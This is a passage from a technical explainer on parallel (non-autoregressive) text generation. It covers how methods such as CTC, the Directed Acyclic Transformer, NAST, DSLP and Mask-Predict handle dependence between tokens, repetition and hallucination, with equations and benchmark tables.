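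| Predicted row | After merging copies | Output |
|---|---|---|
| _ thank thank you | _ thank you | thank you |
| thank _ you _ | thank _ you _ | thank you |
| thank thank you you | thank you | thank you |
| thank _ thank you | thank _ thank you | thank thank you |

The last row shows why merging has to come before deleting. A blank between two copies of a word keeps them from being merged, so the model can still produce intended repetition, such as "very very good".

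Fifteen different rows of four symbols collapse to "thank you". CTC calls each of them an alignment, and training maximises their total probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a \in \beta(y)} \; \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(a_i \mid x)$$

Here $M$ is the length of the row and $\beta(y)$ is the set of rows that collapse to $y$. Long sentences have too many such rows to list, so the training program moves through the $M$ positions in order and keeps a running total for each possible number of output tokens finished so far.

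Suppose a model gives position 1 a 60 percent probability of being "thank" and a 40 percent probability of being blank. Position 2 is certain to be "thank", position 3 is certain to be "you", and position 4 is equally likely to be "you" or blank. Each of the four possible rows has a probability of at most 30 percent, but they all collapse to "thank you", so that output has a probability of 100 percent. The model can therefore be uncertain about where a word starts and ends without lowering the probability of the output.

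CTC also removes the need to predict the length separately, because the number of blanks and repeated symbols determines it. The only limit is that the output can't be longer than the row. This limit is acceptable for translation, where the input and output are usually similar in length, but not for writing a story from a short prompt. For that task, later researchers had to add a length predictor to set the size of the row.

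The collapsing rule removes many of the repeated words typical of one-shot models. In English–German translation, Saharia and colleagues found that repeated tokens made up 16.72 percent of the output of a Mask-Predict model limited to one pass, 0.17 percent of the CTC model's output and 0.04 percent of the human translations. But the CTC model may still predict the same word at neighbouring positions. The rule then deletes the duplicate without making the predictions depend on one another.

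### What CTC does not solve

The CTC formula multiplies probabilities across positions as a plain one-shot model does, but uses symbols in place of words. Suppose "thank you" and "many thanks" are equally good translations. A model might predict "thank" or "many" at position 1, a blank at position 2, "you" or "thanks" at position 3 and a blank at position 4. If each choice is 50/50, the four outputs "thank you", "many thanks", "thank thanks" and "many you" are equally likely. Blanks help when translations place the same words at different positions, but not when they use different words.

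CTC models for translation therefore relied heavily on knowledge distillation. Saharia and colleagues' model scored 25.4 BLEU from English to German with distillation and 15.6 without it.

Word order is another difficulty because CTC assumes a monotonic alignment, in which the row and the output advance in the same order. The German sentence "Ich habe das Buch gelesen" means "I have read the book", but "gelesen" (read) comes last. Doubling the source gives ten positions, and the last two start as copies of "gelesen". However the model spaces the English words, at least one of "read", "the" and "book" has to appear at a position that started as a copy of a German word it doesn't translate.

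The model can still reorder information, because every position can draw on the whole source through the network's attention layers. Saharia and colleagues hypothesised that a deep enough network would learn to do this internally before it predicts the symbols. Their scores suggest that it does so reasonably well for English, German and Romanian.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *CTC-based Non-autoregressive Speech Translation*, thought that ordinary attention could not reorder words well enough, especially between distant languages. To their model, which translates speech into text in another language, they added an attention module that lets later layers attend to the output of an earlier one, much as an AR translation model attends to the source. Across eight European target languages, the model averaged 29.5 BLEU, compared with 29.7 for their AR model, and ran 5.67 times as fast. From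 English to Japanese, where word order differs far more, it scored 16.2, compared with 16.4 for the AR model. All their changes together added 3.0 points from English to German, so better reordering accounts for only part of that gain.

A CTC alignment matches the row of symbols to the output. Saharia and colleagues warn that it is not a word alignment. The training objective does not require a word to translate the source word copied to its position, so a CTC model can write a word with no support in the source. The method restricts the order and number of tokens, but only indirectly their meaning.

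### Filling the row in several steps

Saharia and colleagues also tested Imputer, which fills in the same kind of row over several passes. In training, it learns to complete partly masked alignments. To translate, it starts with a fully masked row and commits a fixed share of the symbols in each pass, such as an eighth with eight passes. As in masked diffusion, it chooses the symbols within a pass independently of one another. Blanks are also symbols, so the model chooses the spacing and the words together.

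| Model | Passes | English–German, BLEU | German–English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 1 | 25.7 | 28.1 |
| Imputer | 1 | 25.8 | 28.4 |
| Imputer | 2 | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Imputer | 4 | 28.0 | 31.0 |
| Imputer | 8 | 28.2 | 31.3 |
| AR model | one per token | 27.8 | 31.2 |

In 2020 these were the best published results for parallel translation. Most of the gain comes from the second pass. The comparison with the AR model slightly favors Imputer, because the versions with several passes were trained on the outputs of a larger AR model that scored 29.5 from English to German. When Imputer was trained on the outputs of an AR model the same size as the baseline, it scored 27.9 with either four or eight passes, still level with the baseline.

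Distillation also helped less as the number of passes grew. It added almost 10 points to the CTC model but only about 3 to Imputer with four or eight passes. A model that can condition on some of its own output depends less on simplified training data.

### Reading the output along a path

A more direct remedy is to keep the single pass but let each token influence which one comes next. *Directed Acyclic Transformer for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) does this by treating the decoder positions as vertices in a graph. The model has many more positions than the output needs, typically eight times the source length. Each vertex holds a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The model also predicts a transition matrix $E$, in which $E_{u,v}$ is the probability that vertex $v$ follows vertex $u$. Each vertex can only lead to later ones, so the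 graph has no loops.

The output is whatever the model reads off along one path from the first vertex to the last. It skips all vertices outside the path. For a path $A = (a_1, \dots, a_M)$, the probability of a translation is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{A} \; \prod_{i=1}^{M-1} E_{a_i, a_{i+1}} \; \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(y_i \mid a_i, x)$$

In the two-city example, four vertices hold "New", "Los", "York" and "Angeles". From the start, the path goes to "New" or "Los" with equal probability. "New" always leads to "York", and "Los" always leads to "Angeles". The model then writes each real city half the time and never writes "New Angeles", because the choice of path carries the one bit of information that a plain one-shot model loses.

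The network still runs only once, because it computes all the vertices and the whole transition matrix in parallel. Reading the path is sequential, but each step only looks up a row of that matrix. The simplest method always follows the most likely transition. A slightly better one, called lookahead, multiplies the probability of each transition by that of the best token at its destination and follows the transition with the highest product.

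Training needs only one reference translation per sentence. As in CTC, the objective adds up the probabilities of all the paths that could produce it. A ten-token translation and 80 vertices give about 23 billion paths, which the program again sums using running totals. Each path affects the training update in proportion to its share of the total probability. Early in training, a sentence changes nearly all the vertices, but later it changes only the few on its most likely paths, so the others can store different translations learned from other sentences.

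CTC lacks this separation. Huang, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of positions in a CTC model and a graph model. The two performed about equally well with twice as many positions as source tokens. Adding more positions did not improve the CTC model, but the graph model kept improving until it had about twelve times as many positions as source tokens.

The table gives their results without distillation, where the multimodality problem is worst. "Glancing" is a training method that shows the model some reference tokens and trains it to predict the rest, showing fewer as the model improves. The graph model also uses this method.

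| Model | English–German, BLEU | Chinese–English, BLEU | Speed relative to AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR model | 28.07 | 23.89 | 1.0 |
| Plain one-shot model | 11.79 | 8.69 | 15.3 |
| CTC | 18.42 | 12.23 | 14.6 |
| CTC with glancing | 25.02 | 19.92 | 14.6 |
| Graph model, lookahead | 26.57 | 22.82 | 13.9 |
| Graph model, beam search and small language model | 27.25 | 24.49 | 7.0 |

The graph helped more in translation from Chinese to English, because the two languages differ more in word order and phrasing. Huang, Zhou and colleagues also matched each reference token to a position on the best alignment and checked whether the model's most likely token there was correct. On held-out Chinese–English sentences, the graph model was correct for 67 percent of tokens and CTC with glancing for 32 percent. They suggest that CTC can shift words to different positions but works poorly when the possible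 translations use different words.

Li and colleagues later found a similar pattern in German-to-English translation. Training on the original data instead of distilled data lowered the CTC model's score by about 3 BLEU points, but the Directed Acyclic Transformer's by only about half a point. Translators in the study also found fewer errors in the Directed Acyclic Transformer's output than in the CTC model's, though more than in the AR model's.

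### What a one-step link misses

The path gives each token a link to the one before, but the link is weak in two ways.

Transitions connect vertices rather than words, so if a vertex gives both "thank" and "many" a high probability, the next transition is the same whichever word the model writes there. Transitions fully capture the dependence between words only when each vertex predicts a single word. Huang, Zhou and colleagues found a possible path in one of their graphs that began "Does that sounds", although lookahead and beam search seldom chose such paths.

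The transition also depends only on the current vertex, not on how the path reached it. *Viterbi Decoding of Directed Acyclic Transformer for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (2022) calls this a Markov hypothesis. Each vertex contains information about the source and the other vertices, but the model computes this information before choosing a path, so it doesn't include which words the path has already produced.

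Li and colleagues describe an error in which the model began a sentence with "By the beginning of November" and, after the word "races", ended it with "until the beginning of November". The phrase fits in either place, and at "races" the model had no record of having already used it. Every pair of neighbouring words is fine, so a model that checks only the step from one word to the next can't detect the error. CTC's collapsing rule wouldn't remove the repetition either, because the copies are not next to each other.

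To test their explanation that weak modelling of dependence causes repetition, Li and colleagues trained an AR model with eleven layers for reading the source and only one for writing the translation. It also tended to repeat phrases, and moving one layer from reading to writing reduced the problem, which supports their explanation. But the AR model repeated itself even though it had access to everything it had written, so limited access to earlier output can't be the only cause. In the graph model, adding one linear layer to each side of the transition calculation also reduced repetition, with only 0.7 percent more parameters and no loss of speed. Some repetition remained because the model still looked back only one step.

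### Staying closer to the input

BLEU scores and repetition counts don't show whether a model invents content. *Directed Acyclic Transformer Pre-training for High-quality Non-autoregressive Text Generation* (Huang, Ke and Huang, 2023) came closer by measuring what share of the content words in the output also appeared in the input. It compared the graph model, trained on a large body of English text, with MASS, an AR model of similar size. For news summaries, the share was 36.3 percent for the graph model and 35.1 percent for MASS. For replies in a conversation, where the input was a description of the speaker, it was 21.1 percent for the graph model and 19.6 percent for MASS.

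Their explanation is that the words an AR model has already written can lead its output away from the input, while a parallel model relies on the input alone. The differences are small, and shared words are only a rough sign of faithfulness, since a summary can be good without reusing the input's words, or reuse them and still be false. The graph model's output also isn't tied to particular input words, so the result is evidence about parallel prediction more than about alignment.

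Three human annotators ranked questions that the graph model and MASS had generated for 150 text passages. They preferred the grammar of MASS in 37 percent of comparisons and that of the graph model in 15 percent, with the rest tied. The two models were about equal on whether the question suited the passage.

In one example, the passage named JFK as the busiest American airport for international passengers and Newark Liberty as the fourth busiest, and the models had to write a question with the answer "Newark Liberty". The graph model correctly asked for the fourth busiest. MASS asked for "the busiest airport in new york", which is fluent but has a different answer. In another example, about bank deposits, MASS wrote a grammatical question, while the graph model wrote an ungrammatical one that began "how much is the fdic guarantee the funds".

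### Translating before the sentence has ended

Simultaneous translation is the clearest case of alignment reducing unsupported words. The system has to start translating before the speaker finishes, when only part of the source is available. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Non-autoregressive Streaming Transformer for Simultaneous Translation*, built a parallel model for this task, NAST, and measured its hallucination rate directly.

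They argue that ordinary training teaches AR models to guess. In the reference translation of "Ich habe das Buch gelesen", "read" is the third word, so a model that has received only "Ich habe das" may have to predict "read" before "gelesen" arrives. Training on many such pairs rewards plausible guesses.

AR training adds a second problem because it gives the model the earlier words of the reference. When the model predicts "the", its context already includes "read", even if "gelesen" has not yet arrived. The model therefore trains with information about the source that it won't have in use. Ma and colleagues attribute hallucination in these systems to both effects.

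Each time a source token arrives, NAST copies it three times and predicts three symbols in parallel, each of which can be a word, a repeat or a blank. Collapsing these symbols leaves between zero and three new words per source token. Blanks and repeats let the model wait for more input without a separate rule for when to write. The model predicts each symbol without conditioning on earlier output words, so reference words can't leak information about source words that haven't arrived yet.

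Plain CTC would still force the model to follow the word order of the reference. Ma and colleagues therefore relaxed the monotonic alignment. They first trained NAST with CTC, then replaced that objective with one that compares pairs of neighbouring words, wherever they occur:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{2\sum_{g} \min\{C_g(y),\, C_g(\theta)\}}{\sum_{g} \big(C_g(y) + C_g(\theta)\big)}$$

$C_g(y)$ is the number of times the pair $g$ occurs in the reference, and $C_g(\theta)$ is the number expected in the model's output. In one test sentence, the German source began "die Premierminister Indiens und Japans". The reference translation was "India and Japan prime ministers", but NAST produced "the prime ministers of India and Japan", which follows the German order. CTC would not count this phrase as a match for the reference, while the new objective would reward it for containing three of the reference's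 four word pairs. This lets the model translate each word as it arrives instead of predicting a later one.

The second training stage raised translation quality at every setting. Lag here means how many source tokens the translation trails the speaker by, on average.

| Extra source tokens before starting | Lag, CTC only | BLEU, CTC only | Lag, word pairs added | BLEU, word pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
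| 0 | 3.42 | 28.84 | 4.02 | 30.69 |
| 3 | 5.11 | 29.72 | 5.83 | 31.58 |
| 5 | 6.56 | 30.12 | 6.85 | 31.70 |
| 7 | 8.20 | 30.68 | 8.44 | 31.94 |

The lag also rose slightly, but this can't explain the gain. With the new objective, NAST at a lag of 4 tokens matched the quality of CTC alone at a lag of 8.

Ma and colleagues measured hallucination as the share of output tokens aligned to no source word. They compared NAST with the Hidden Markov Transformer (HMT), then the best sequential system for simultaneous translation, on German–English news. NAST's hallucination rate was clearly lower than HMT's, with all the plotted rates between about 4.5 and 9 percent. Both models' rates fell as the translation lagged further behind the speaker, since more of the source was available. When the lag was less than one token, NAST also scored nearly 6 BLEU points higher than HMT.

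NAST differs from HMT in its architecture and training objective, and it learned from distilled translations, so the result doesn't show that parallel prediction by itself causes the improvement. Ma and colleagues' explanation applies only when part of the source is missing, so the finding is weak evidence about translating complete sentences. They also didn't report hallucination rates for English–Romanian, where word order is more similar and NAST's advantage in quality was smaller.

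Sequential models can also reduce such guessing if they learn when to wait. *LLMs Can Achieve High-quality Simultaneous Machine Translation as Efficiently as Offline* (2025) applied the same measure to EAST, a large language model that uses the meaning of the text to determine when to read and when to write. At every lag, EAST had a lower hallucination rate than a similar model that followed a fixed schedule. The study did not include NAST, so it does not show which approach hallucinates less.

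NAST's closer tie to the source did not make its output consistent. A separate language model scored its translations as less fluent than HMT's. In another example from Ma and colleagues, NAST included both meanings of the German word "sicher", "sure" and "safe", and produced "it looks as if no one can expect to be sure safe". The hallucination rate would not count this error if the aligner linked both adjectives to "sicher".

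## Does refining a draft from layer to layer make one-pass output more consistent?

NAST produced "sure safe" because it chose the two words independently. A single pass still leaves some room for coordination, because the network has many layers and, in most of them, each output position can use the current state of other positions. If those states contained a draft of the output, later layers could detect "sure safe" and correct it before the model produces its final words.

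Training does little to make a plain one-shot model form such a draft, because the loss is computed only from the last layer's output. Several designs therefore have the middle layers produce an explicit intermediate result for later layers to use, such as an alignment or a tentative translation.

### What the layers can share

Suppose a model is translating "thank you" into German, and its third layer has drafted "danke Dank", a mixture of "danke schön" and "vielen Dank". If the next layer keeps the first word and fits the second to it, the result is "danke schön". But if both positions adjust at the same time, the first becomes "vielen" to match "Dank", the second becomes "schön" to match "danke", and the result is "vielen schön". The network therefore has to learn a rule that treats the two positions differently, for instance by keeping the left word and changing the right one. It can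 learn this because each position carries a code for its place in the sentence.

However many layers there are, the output probability is still a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p\big(y_i \mid h_i^{(N)}(x)\big)$$

The state of position $i$ after the last of $N$ layers, $h_i^{(N)}(x)$, depends only on the input $x$, so the same input always gives the same draft, and the final draws remain independent. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) similarly notes that self-conditioning, which feeds a model's earlier prediction back to it, adds an input that is a deterministic function of what the model already has.

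Layers can therefore help only by changing the marginals. If the last layer gives "danke" and "schön" 98 percent each, independent draws produce "danke schön" 96 percent of the time, but "vielen Dank", which is equally correct, almost disappears. The lower bound that Fei Huang and colleagues proved for one-step generation still applies. As with the two cities, settling on one answer worsens the likelihood, so a last layer that maximised likelihood perfectly would return to an even split between the two translations, regardless of the draft. In practice, a draft helps if the training data contain few alternatives, if the training method favours one of them, or if the extra supervision improves the marginals.

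Kawamura and colleagues measured such a shift in diffusion models, although their feedback runs between passes instead of layers. After each pass, they replace the input at every remaining blank with a blend of the blank marker and the most likely tokens for that position. They tested this on 70 short prompts with two to four blanks. For each prompt, they compared the product of the marginals with a reference distribution, which the same model produced by filling the blanks one at a time. The reverse KL divergence fell from 2.20 to 0.25 for LLaDA and from 4.27 to 1.76 for Dream. This measure heavily penalises combinations that are improbable under the reference but only lightly penalises missing a valid alternative, so a model can score well by settling on one answer.

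The effect of layer-to-layer refinement on longer outputs varied. It raised Dream's accuracy on HumanEval from 17.7 to 32.3 percent when the model committed four tokens per step, but it did not improve LLaDA's results on GSM8K at eight tokens per step.

### Keeping the place in a text

In speech synthesis, the draft can be an alignment, which matches each moment of sound to a part of the text. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Text-to-Speech* (Peng, Ping and colleagues, 2020) presents ParaNet, which turns text into a spectrogram, a record of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. A separate program turns the spectrogram into audio. The text already supplies the words, but ParaNet has to predict the alignment. If the alignment is wrong, ParaNet repeats, skips or mispronounces words.

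The AR baseline, based on Deep Voice 3, uses the sound it has already generated to help track its place in the text. ParaNet generates every moment in parallel, so its first attention block can use only position. The training recordings average 6.3 spectrogram frames per text symbol, and each output step covers four frames. ParaNet scales its position codes to match, so attention starts out along a diagonal, pointing a third of the way through the text when it is a third of the way through the sound. This alignment is only approximate because some sounds last longer than others. Each later layer combines information from neighbouring moments and computes the attention again, which gradually makes the alignment more precise.

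During training, an extra loss pulls the attention in every block towards that of the trained AR model:

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k,\,j,\,i} a_{ij}\,\log b^{(k)}_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight the AR model gives to text symbol $i$ at output step $j$, and $b^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the corresponding weight in ParaNet's $k$-th block. The sum covers all $K$ blocks, all $N$ output steps and every text symbol. ParaNet produced mostly noise without this loss and unintelligible speech without the position codes.

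ParaNet can also restrict attention when it generates speech. Output step $j$ may then attend only to text symbols within about three places of $j \times 4/6.3$, rounded to a whole number. At step 63 the centre is symbol 40, so the model can attend to symbols 37 to 43 but not to a distant word.

Peng and colleagues counted errors on 100 difficult sentences with dates, acronyms, web addresses, repeated words and foreign names. If a sentence had several errors of the same kind, they counted them as one.

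| Model | Attention window | Repeated words | Mispronunciations | Skipped words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR baseline | no | 12 | 10 | 15 | 37 |
| ParaNet, 6 layers | no | 4 | 11 | 11 | 26 |
| ParaNet, 12 layers | no | 5 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| ParaNet, 17 layers | no | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| AR baseline | yes | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| ParaNet, 6 layers | yes | 3 | 10 | 3 | 16 |
| ParaNet, 12 layers | yes | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
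| ParaNet, 17 layers | yes | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

ParaNet made fewer errors with more layers, which fits the idea of gradual refinement, but the added layers also made the model larger. The window helped the AR baseline more than anything else in the table. When both systems used it, ParaNet's error total differed from the baseline's by only two, and shallower versions of ParaNet with the window did worse than the baseline.

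Peng and colleagues attribute ParaNet's advantage without the window to a mismatch between the AR model's inputs in training and synthesis. The AR model trains on real earlier frames but has to use its own predictions at synthesis, so its errors accumulate. ParaNet receives only text in both.

These counts come closer to measuring hallucination than most metrics in this area, since a repeated word is speech that the text doesn't support. They are weaker evidence about independent choices between tokens, because ParaNet predicts one numerical value for each point of the spectrogram rather than sampling from a set of alternatives.

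### Passing a draft translation through the decoder

Chenyang Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Autoregressive Translation with Layer-Wise Prediction and Deep Supervision*, made the draft explicit. In their design, called DSLP, every decoder layer predicts a whole translation. Layer $n$ turns its state $h_t^{(n)}$ at position $t$ into word probabilities and takes the likeliest word:

$$p(y_t^{(n)} \mid h_t^{(n)}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t^{(n)}), \qquad \hat{y}_t^{(n)} = \arg\max p(y_t^{(n)} \mid h_t^{(n)})$$

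It then joins the vector for that word (its embedding) to the state, and a matrix $W_c$ converts the pair into the input for the next layer:

$$\tilde{h}_t^{(n)} = W_c\,[\,h_t^{(n)};\ \mathrm{emb}(\hat{y}_t^{(n)})\,]$$

Through attention, each position in the next layer can read the words drafted at every other position. The last layer's prediction is the output.

"Deep supervision" means that training compares the draft from every layer with the reference translation, not just the final output. The model maximises

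$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t^{(n)})$$

where $y_t^{(n)}$ is the reference word at position $t$, as predicted by layer $n$.

An ablation on English–German separates the two parts. The scores are BLEU:

| Decoder layers | Plain one-shot model | Feedback only | Deep supervision only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21.18 | 21.22 | 21.84 | 22.72 |
| 12 | 22.22 | 22.24 | 22.66 | 23.56 |
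| 18 | 21.63 | 22.29 | 22.99 | 24.22 |

Feedback by itself had almost no effect at 6 and 12 layers. The middle layers' drafts scored zero BLEU, so later layers had no useful draft to build on. With deep supervision alone, the drafts were reasonable but stopped improving in the last few layers. With feedback and deep supervision together, they kept improving through the final layer.

Early drafts may be poor during training, so another method, mixed training, replaces 30 percent of the drafted words with words from the reference. The theory that Fei Huang and colleagues published the following year suggests why this helps. If the first word is given as "danke", only "schön" is plausible for the second, so the training task has a lower conditional total correlation. Mixed training also teaches the layers to use neighbouring words.

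| Model | English–German, BLEU | German–English, BLEU | Time per sentence (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR model | 27.48 | 31.21 | 326.8 |
| Plain one-shot model | 21.18 | 24.93 | 20.9 |
| with DSLP | 22.72 | 25.83 | 22.1 |
| with DSLP and mixed training | 24.17 | 28.63 | 22.1 |
| CTC | 25.72 | 29.89 | 21.0 |
| with DSLP | 26.85 | 31.16 | 22.1 |
| with DSLP and mixed training | 27.02 | 31.61 | 22.1 |

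All the parallel models were trained on distilled data, which already reduces the number of competing translations. The best version beat the autoregressive model at translating from German to English and in both directions between English and Romanian.

The evidence on repetition is weaker. Repeated tokens were common in the first layer's output but made up less than 15 percent of the last layer's, and deeper models had fewer of them. Chenyang Huang and colleagues don't give the rate for the same model without feedback, so the reduction due to DSLP is unknown. They also report no measure of hallucination.

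Two of their German–English examples show how refinement can change a draft. In the first, the opening layer drafted "Would I meet meet meet minded minded minded after", followed by three pieces of the word "dark". The last layer produced "Would I only meet like-minded people after", but still repeated "dark" once.

In the second example, the first layer produced "must be overcome the pursuit for a common path", which is ungrammatical but includes the verb from the source. The last layer produced "must be the pursuit for a common path". It had inserted a comma earlier in the sentence and, because the length was fixed, dropped "overcome" to make room. The later draft reads more smoothly but no longer means what the source says. Chenyang Huang and colleagues suspect that the model predicted the wrong length.

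### Returning a transcript to the encoder

Nozaki and Komatsu (2021), in *Relaxing the Conditional Independence Assumption of CTC-based ASR*, used the same idea for speech recognition. Their model has 18 encoder layers, and after every third one except the last it predicts a full row of CTC symbols. If $X_l^{\text{out}}$ is the output of layer $l$ and $Z_l$ holds the symbol probabilities for every moment of the recording, the next layer receives

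$$X_{l+1}^{\text{in}} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(X_l^{\text{out}}) + \mathrm{Linear}(Z_l)$$

LayerNorm rescales the states, and the linear map converts the probabilities to the same size. The model passes on the whole distribution, so later layers also receive information about how uncertain the draft is, whereas DSLP passes on only the most likely word. Half of the training loss comes from the final prediction and half from the average over the five intermediate ones.

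InterCTC is the natural comparison because it has the same intermediate losses but doesn't feed the predictions back. The table gives the percentage of wrong words for the two English datasets and of wrong characters for Mandarin.

| Model | TEDLIUM2 (English talks) | WSJ (English news) | AISHELL-1 (Mandarin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 12.2 | 14.9 | 6.2 |
| InterCTC | 10.1 | 12.7 | 5.7 |
| Self-conditioned CTC | 9.4 | 11.9 | 5.3 |
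| AR model | 10.2 | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| AR model, beam search | 9.2 | 10.3 | 5.4 |

Most of the gain on the English datasets came from the intermediate losses. Feedback added another 0.7 and 0.8 points there and 0.4 in Mandarin, with little loss of speed on the English data. A second ablation, which varied the number of intermediate predictions, gives better evidence that later layers use the drafts. Adding predictions barely helped InterCTC, but it kept lowering the error rate in the version with feedback, at both 12 and 18 layers.

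The model did worst relative to the AR baseline on WSJ, where each token is a single letter. Nozaki and Komatsu suggest that the dependencies between letters are too strong for the encoder to capture fully in one pass. They also state that the symbols in the last layer remain conditionally independent.

In one example, the speaker really did repeat a word, saying "panoramic panoramic imaging". The draft after layer 15 read "panoramic panoronic", and the final layer corrected the second word without deleting it. A rule against repetition would have removed a word the speaker said. The evaluation uses only word and character error rates, so it doesn't show whether feedback reduces invented words in particular. The design is still used, for example in *WCTC-Biasing* (2025), a method for steering a recogniser towards chosen keywords, and in the much larger speech model OWSM-CTC.

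### Growing a sentence from its grammar

*Tree-Structured Non-Autoregressive Decoding for Sequence-to-Sequence Text Generation* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that also works layer by layer, but its layers are levels of a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and words. The model starts with a single node for the whole sentence. At each level, it predicts how many branches every phrase has, then labels all the new nodes in parallel. A node with one branch becomes a word. Each level takes two runs of the decoder, so this isn't one-pass generation, although it needs fewer runs than writing word by word.

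The tree sets part of the structure before the words appear. Words on lower levels can depend on those higher up, but words on the same level are still independent of each other.

| Model | German–English, BLEU | Speed relative to AR | English–German, BLEU | Speed relative to AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR model | 35.64 | 1.0 | 27.37 | 1.0 |
| Plain one-shot model | 21.71 | 7.5 | 13.07 | 8.5 |
| Directed Acyclic Transformer | 32.99 | 5.7 | 23.14 | 5.7 |
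| Tree-structured model | 33.53 | 1.2 | 23.37 | 2.2 |

These models were trained on the original translations, without distillation. The tree-structured model is far better than the plain one, but it improves only slightly on the Directed Acyclic Transformer and is much slower.

In an ablation, Ji and colleagues replaced the parse trees with balanced binary trees that had no grammatical labels, and BLEU fell to 20.35 and 12.25, below the plain one-shot model. Most words were then generated simultaneously on the last level, and the earlier levels provided little information to keep them consistent. As with DSLP, intermediate steps helped only when they contained useful information. Ji and colleagues measured BLEU, and ROUGE on a paraphrasing task, but not hallucination.

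### Thinking longer before committing

Diffusion language models also run through many layers before they commit any tokens. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, read out LLaDA's predictions at every layer. In the later layers, more predictions changed to match the model's own final text than changed away from it. This shows that the layers converge, but not that the final answer is correct, and the test covered only ten GSM8K problems. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found that predictions form gradually in two small diffusion models but abruptly, at particular layers, in LLaDA and Dream. The larger models may therefore have few layers in which a readable draft can be corrected.

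*dLoop* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats six of LLaDA's 32 layers before each time the model commits tokens. Each repeat combines the previous result with the original representation of the text, updating the internal states without changing any tokens. After fine-tuning, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.0 percent without repeats to 79.2 percent with two, then fell to 78.2 percent with three.

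To find out where the benefit came from, they undid the effect of one repeat at selected positions. Undoing it at the blanks changed the most likely token in 47.8 percent of cases, compared with 19.4 percent for the prompt and 10.4 percent for committed tokens. This suggests that blanks influence one another before the model fills them. However, the blank whose prediction they measured seems to be among those they reset, so some of the effect may come from its own state rather than its neighbours. In full decoding of 700 GSM8K problems, keeping only the updates at the blanks solved 12 more problems than keeping only the updates elsewhere. The tests measured accuracy in mathematics and coding, and did not separately count inconsistent or invented text.

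### Drawing the random numbers first

All of these designs leave the random draw until after the last layer. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (Draxler, Will and colleagues, 2025) moves it to the start. The network receives random numbers as part of its input and computes the tokens deterministically. In the two-city example, the outputs at both positions could depend on the same random number, giving "New York" if it is below one half and "Los Angeles" otherwise. Each city then appears half the time, with no mixtures.

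Draxler and colleagues proved that a single call of such a model can represent any dependence between tokens. This doesn't contradict the floor for one-shot models, which assumes that tokens are independent given the input text, because shared random numbers remove that assumption. Their model can learn from an existing AR model or without a teacher. It gave a 2.4-fold speedup on a speculative decoding benchmark, but speculative decoding checks the drafted tokens, so the result doesn't show how consistent unchecked text would be.

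## Do repeated passes repair the output or preserve its first mistakes?

A one-pass model chooses its final tokens independently of one another, however many layers it has. In iterative refinement, the model runs again and can use the words chosen in the first pass. But later passes also build on the first pass's errors, and may fit the rest of the sentence to them.

### Three ways to revise a draft

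The simplest method rewrites everything. Lee, Mansimov and Cho (2018), in *Deterministic Non-Autoregressive Neural Sequence Modeling by Iterative Refinement*, used one decoder to write a first draft and a second to revise it as often as needed. At pass $l$, the second decoder reads the source $x$ and the whole previous draft $\hat{y}^{(l-1)}$, then picks the likeliest word for every position in parallel:

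$$\hat{y}_t^{(l)} = \arg\max_{w}\; p\big(y_t = w \mid \hat{y}^{(l-1)}, x\big)$$

In principle, the probability of a translation should be a sum over all possible series of drafts, which would capture the dependence between words. There are too many series to add up, so the method keeps only one draft per pass. It therefore loses the alternative translations, which is acceptable when only one is needed.

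During training, the second decoder corrects either its own earlier draft or a reference translation with words repeated, swapped or replaced at random. Decoding can stop once the draft no longer changes. Under this rule, the model scored 27.01 BLEU on a small English–German dataset, compared with 28.98 for an AR model with beam search, and ran about twice as fast. But Lee and colleagues had to merge neighbouring copies of the same word after decoding, which raised their best models' scores by 0.7 to 0.9 BLEU. They concluded that refinement alone was not enough to remove repetition.

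Mask-Predict, by Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019), keeps the more confident part of each draft and replaces the rest. If the output has $N$ tokens and the model runs $T$ times, pass $t$ (counting from zero) blanks the

$$n = N \cdot \frac{T-t}{T}$$

tokens with the lowest probabilities. For 20 tokens and ten passes, the second pass blanks 18 tokens, the third 16 and the last 2. A newly predicted token gets a new probability, while a kept token retains the score from the pass that produced it. The model chose its earliest words with little context, so their scores tend to be low and the algorithm usually returns to them.

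Both methods fix the length before the first draft. Gu, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Levenshtein Transformer*, removed this limit by letting the model edit its draft in three moves:

1. Delete any tokens that look wrong.
2. Choose how many placeholders to insert in each gap.
3. Fill all the placeholders in parallel.

The rounds continue until nothing changes, the edits start to undo one another, or the model reaches a set limit. One test sentence was "The latter coil generated 2.2 T in liquid helium." The first Japanese draft contained "liquid", "helium" and "2.2" twice each, and had no words for "coil" or "generated". In the second round, the model deleted the duplicates and inserted the missing words.

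From English to German, the model needed about two rounds per sentence and scored 27.27 BLEU in 92 milliseconds. The AR baseline with beam search scored 27.17 in 369 milliseconds. A round can take three runs of the network, one for each move, so two rounds take more computation than two ordinary passes. The result also depends on knowledge distillation, since the same model scored only 25.20 when trained on the original translations.

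### One error repaired, another preserved

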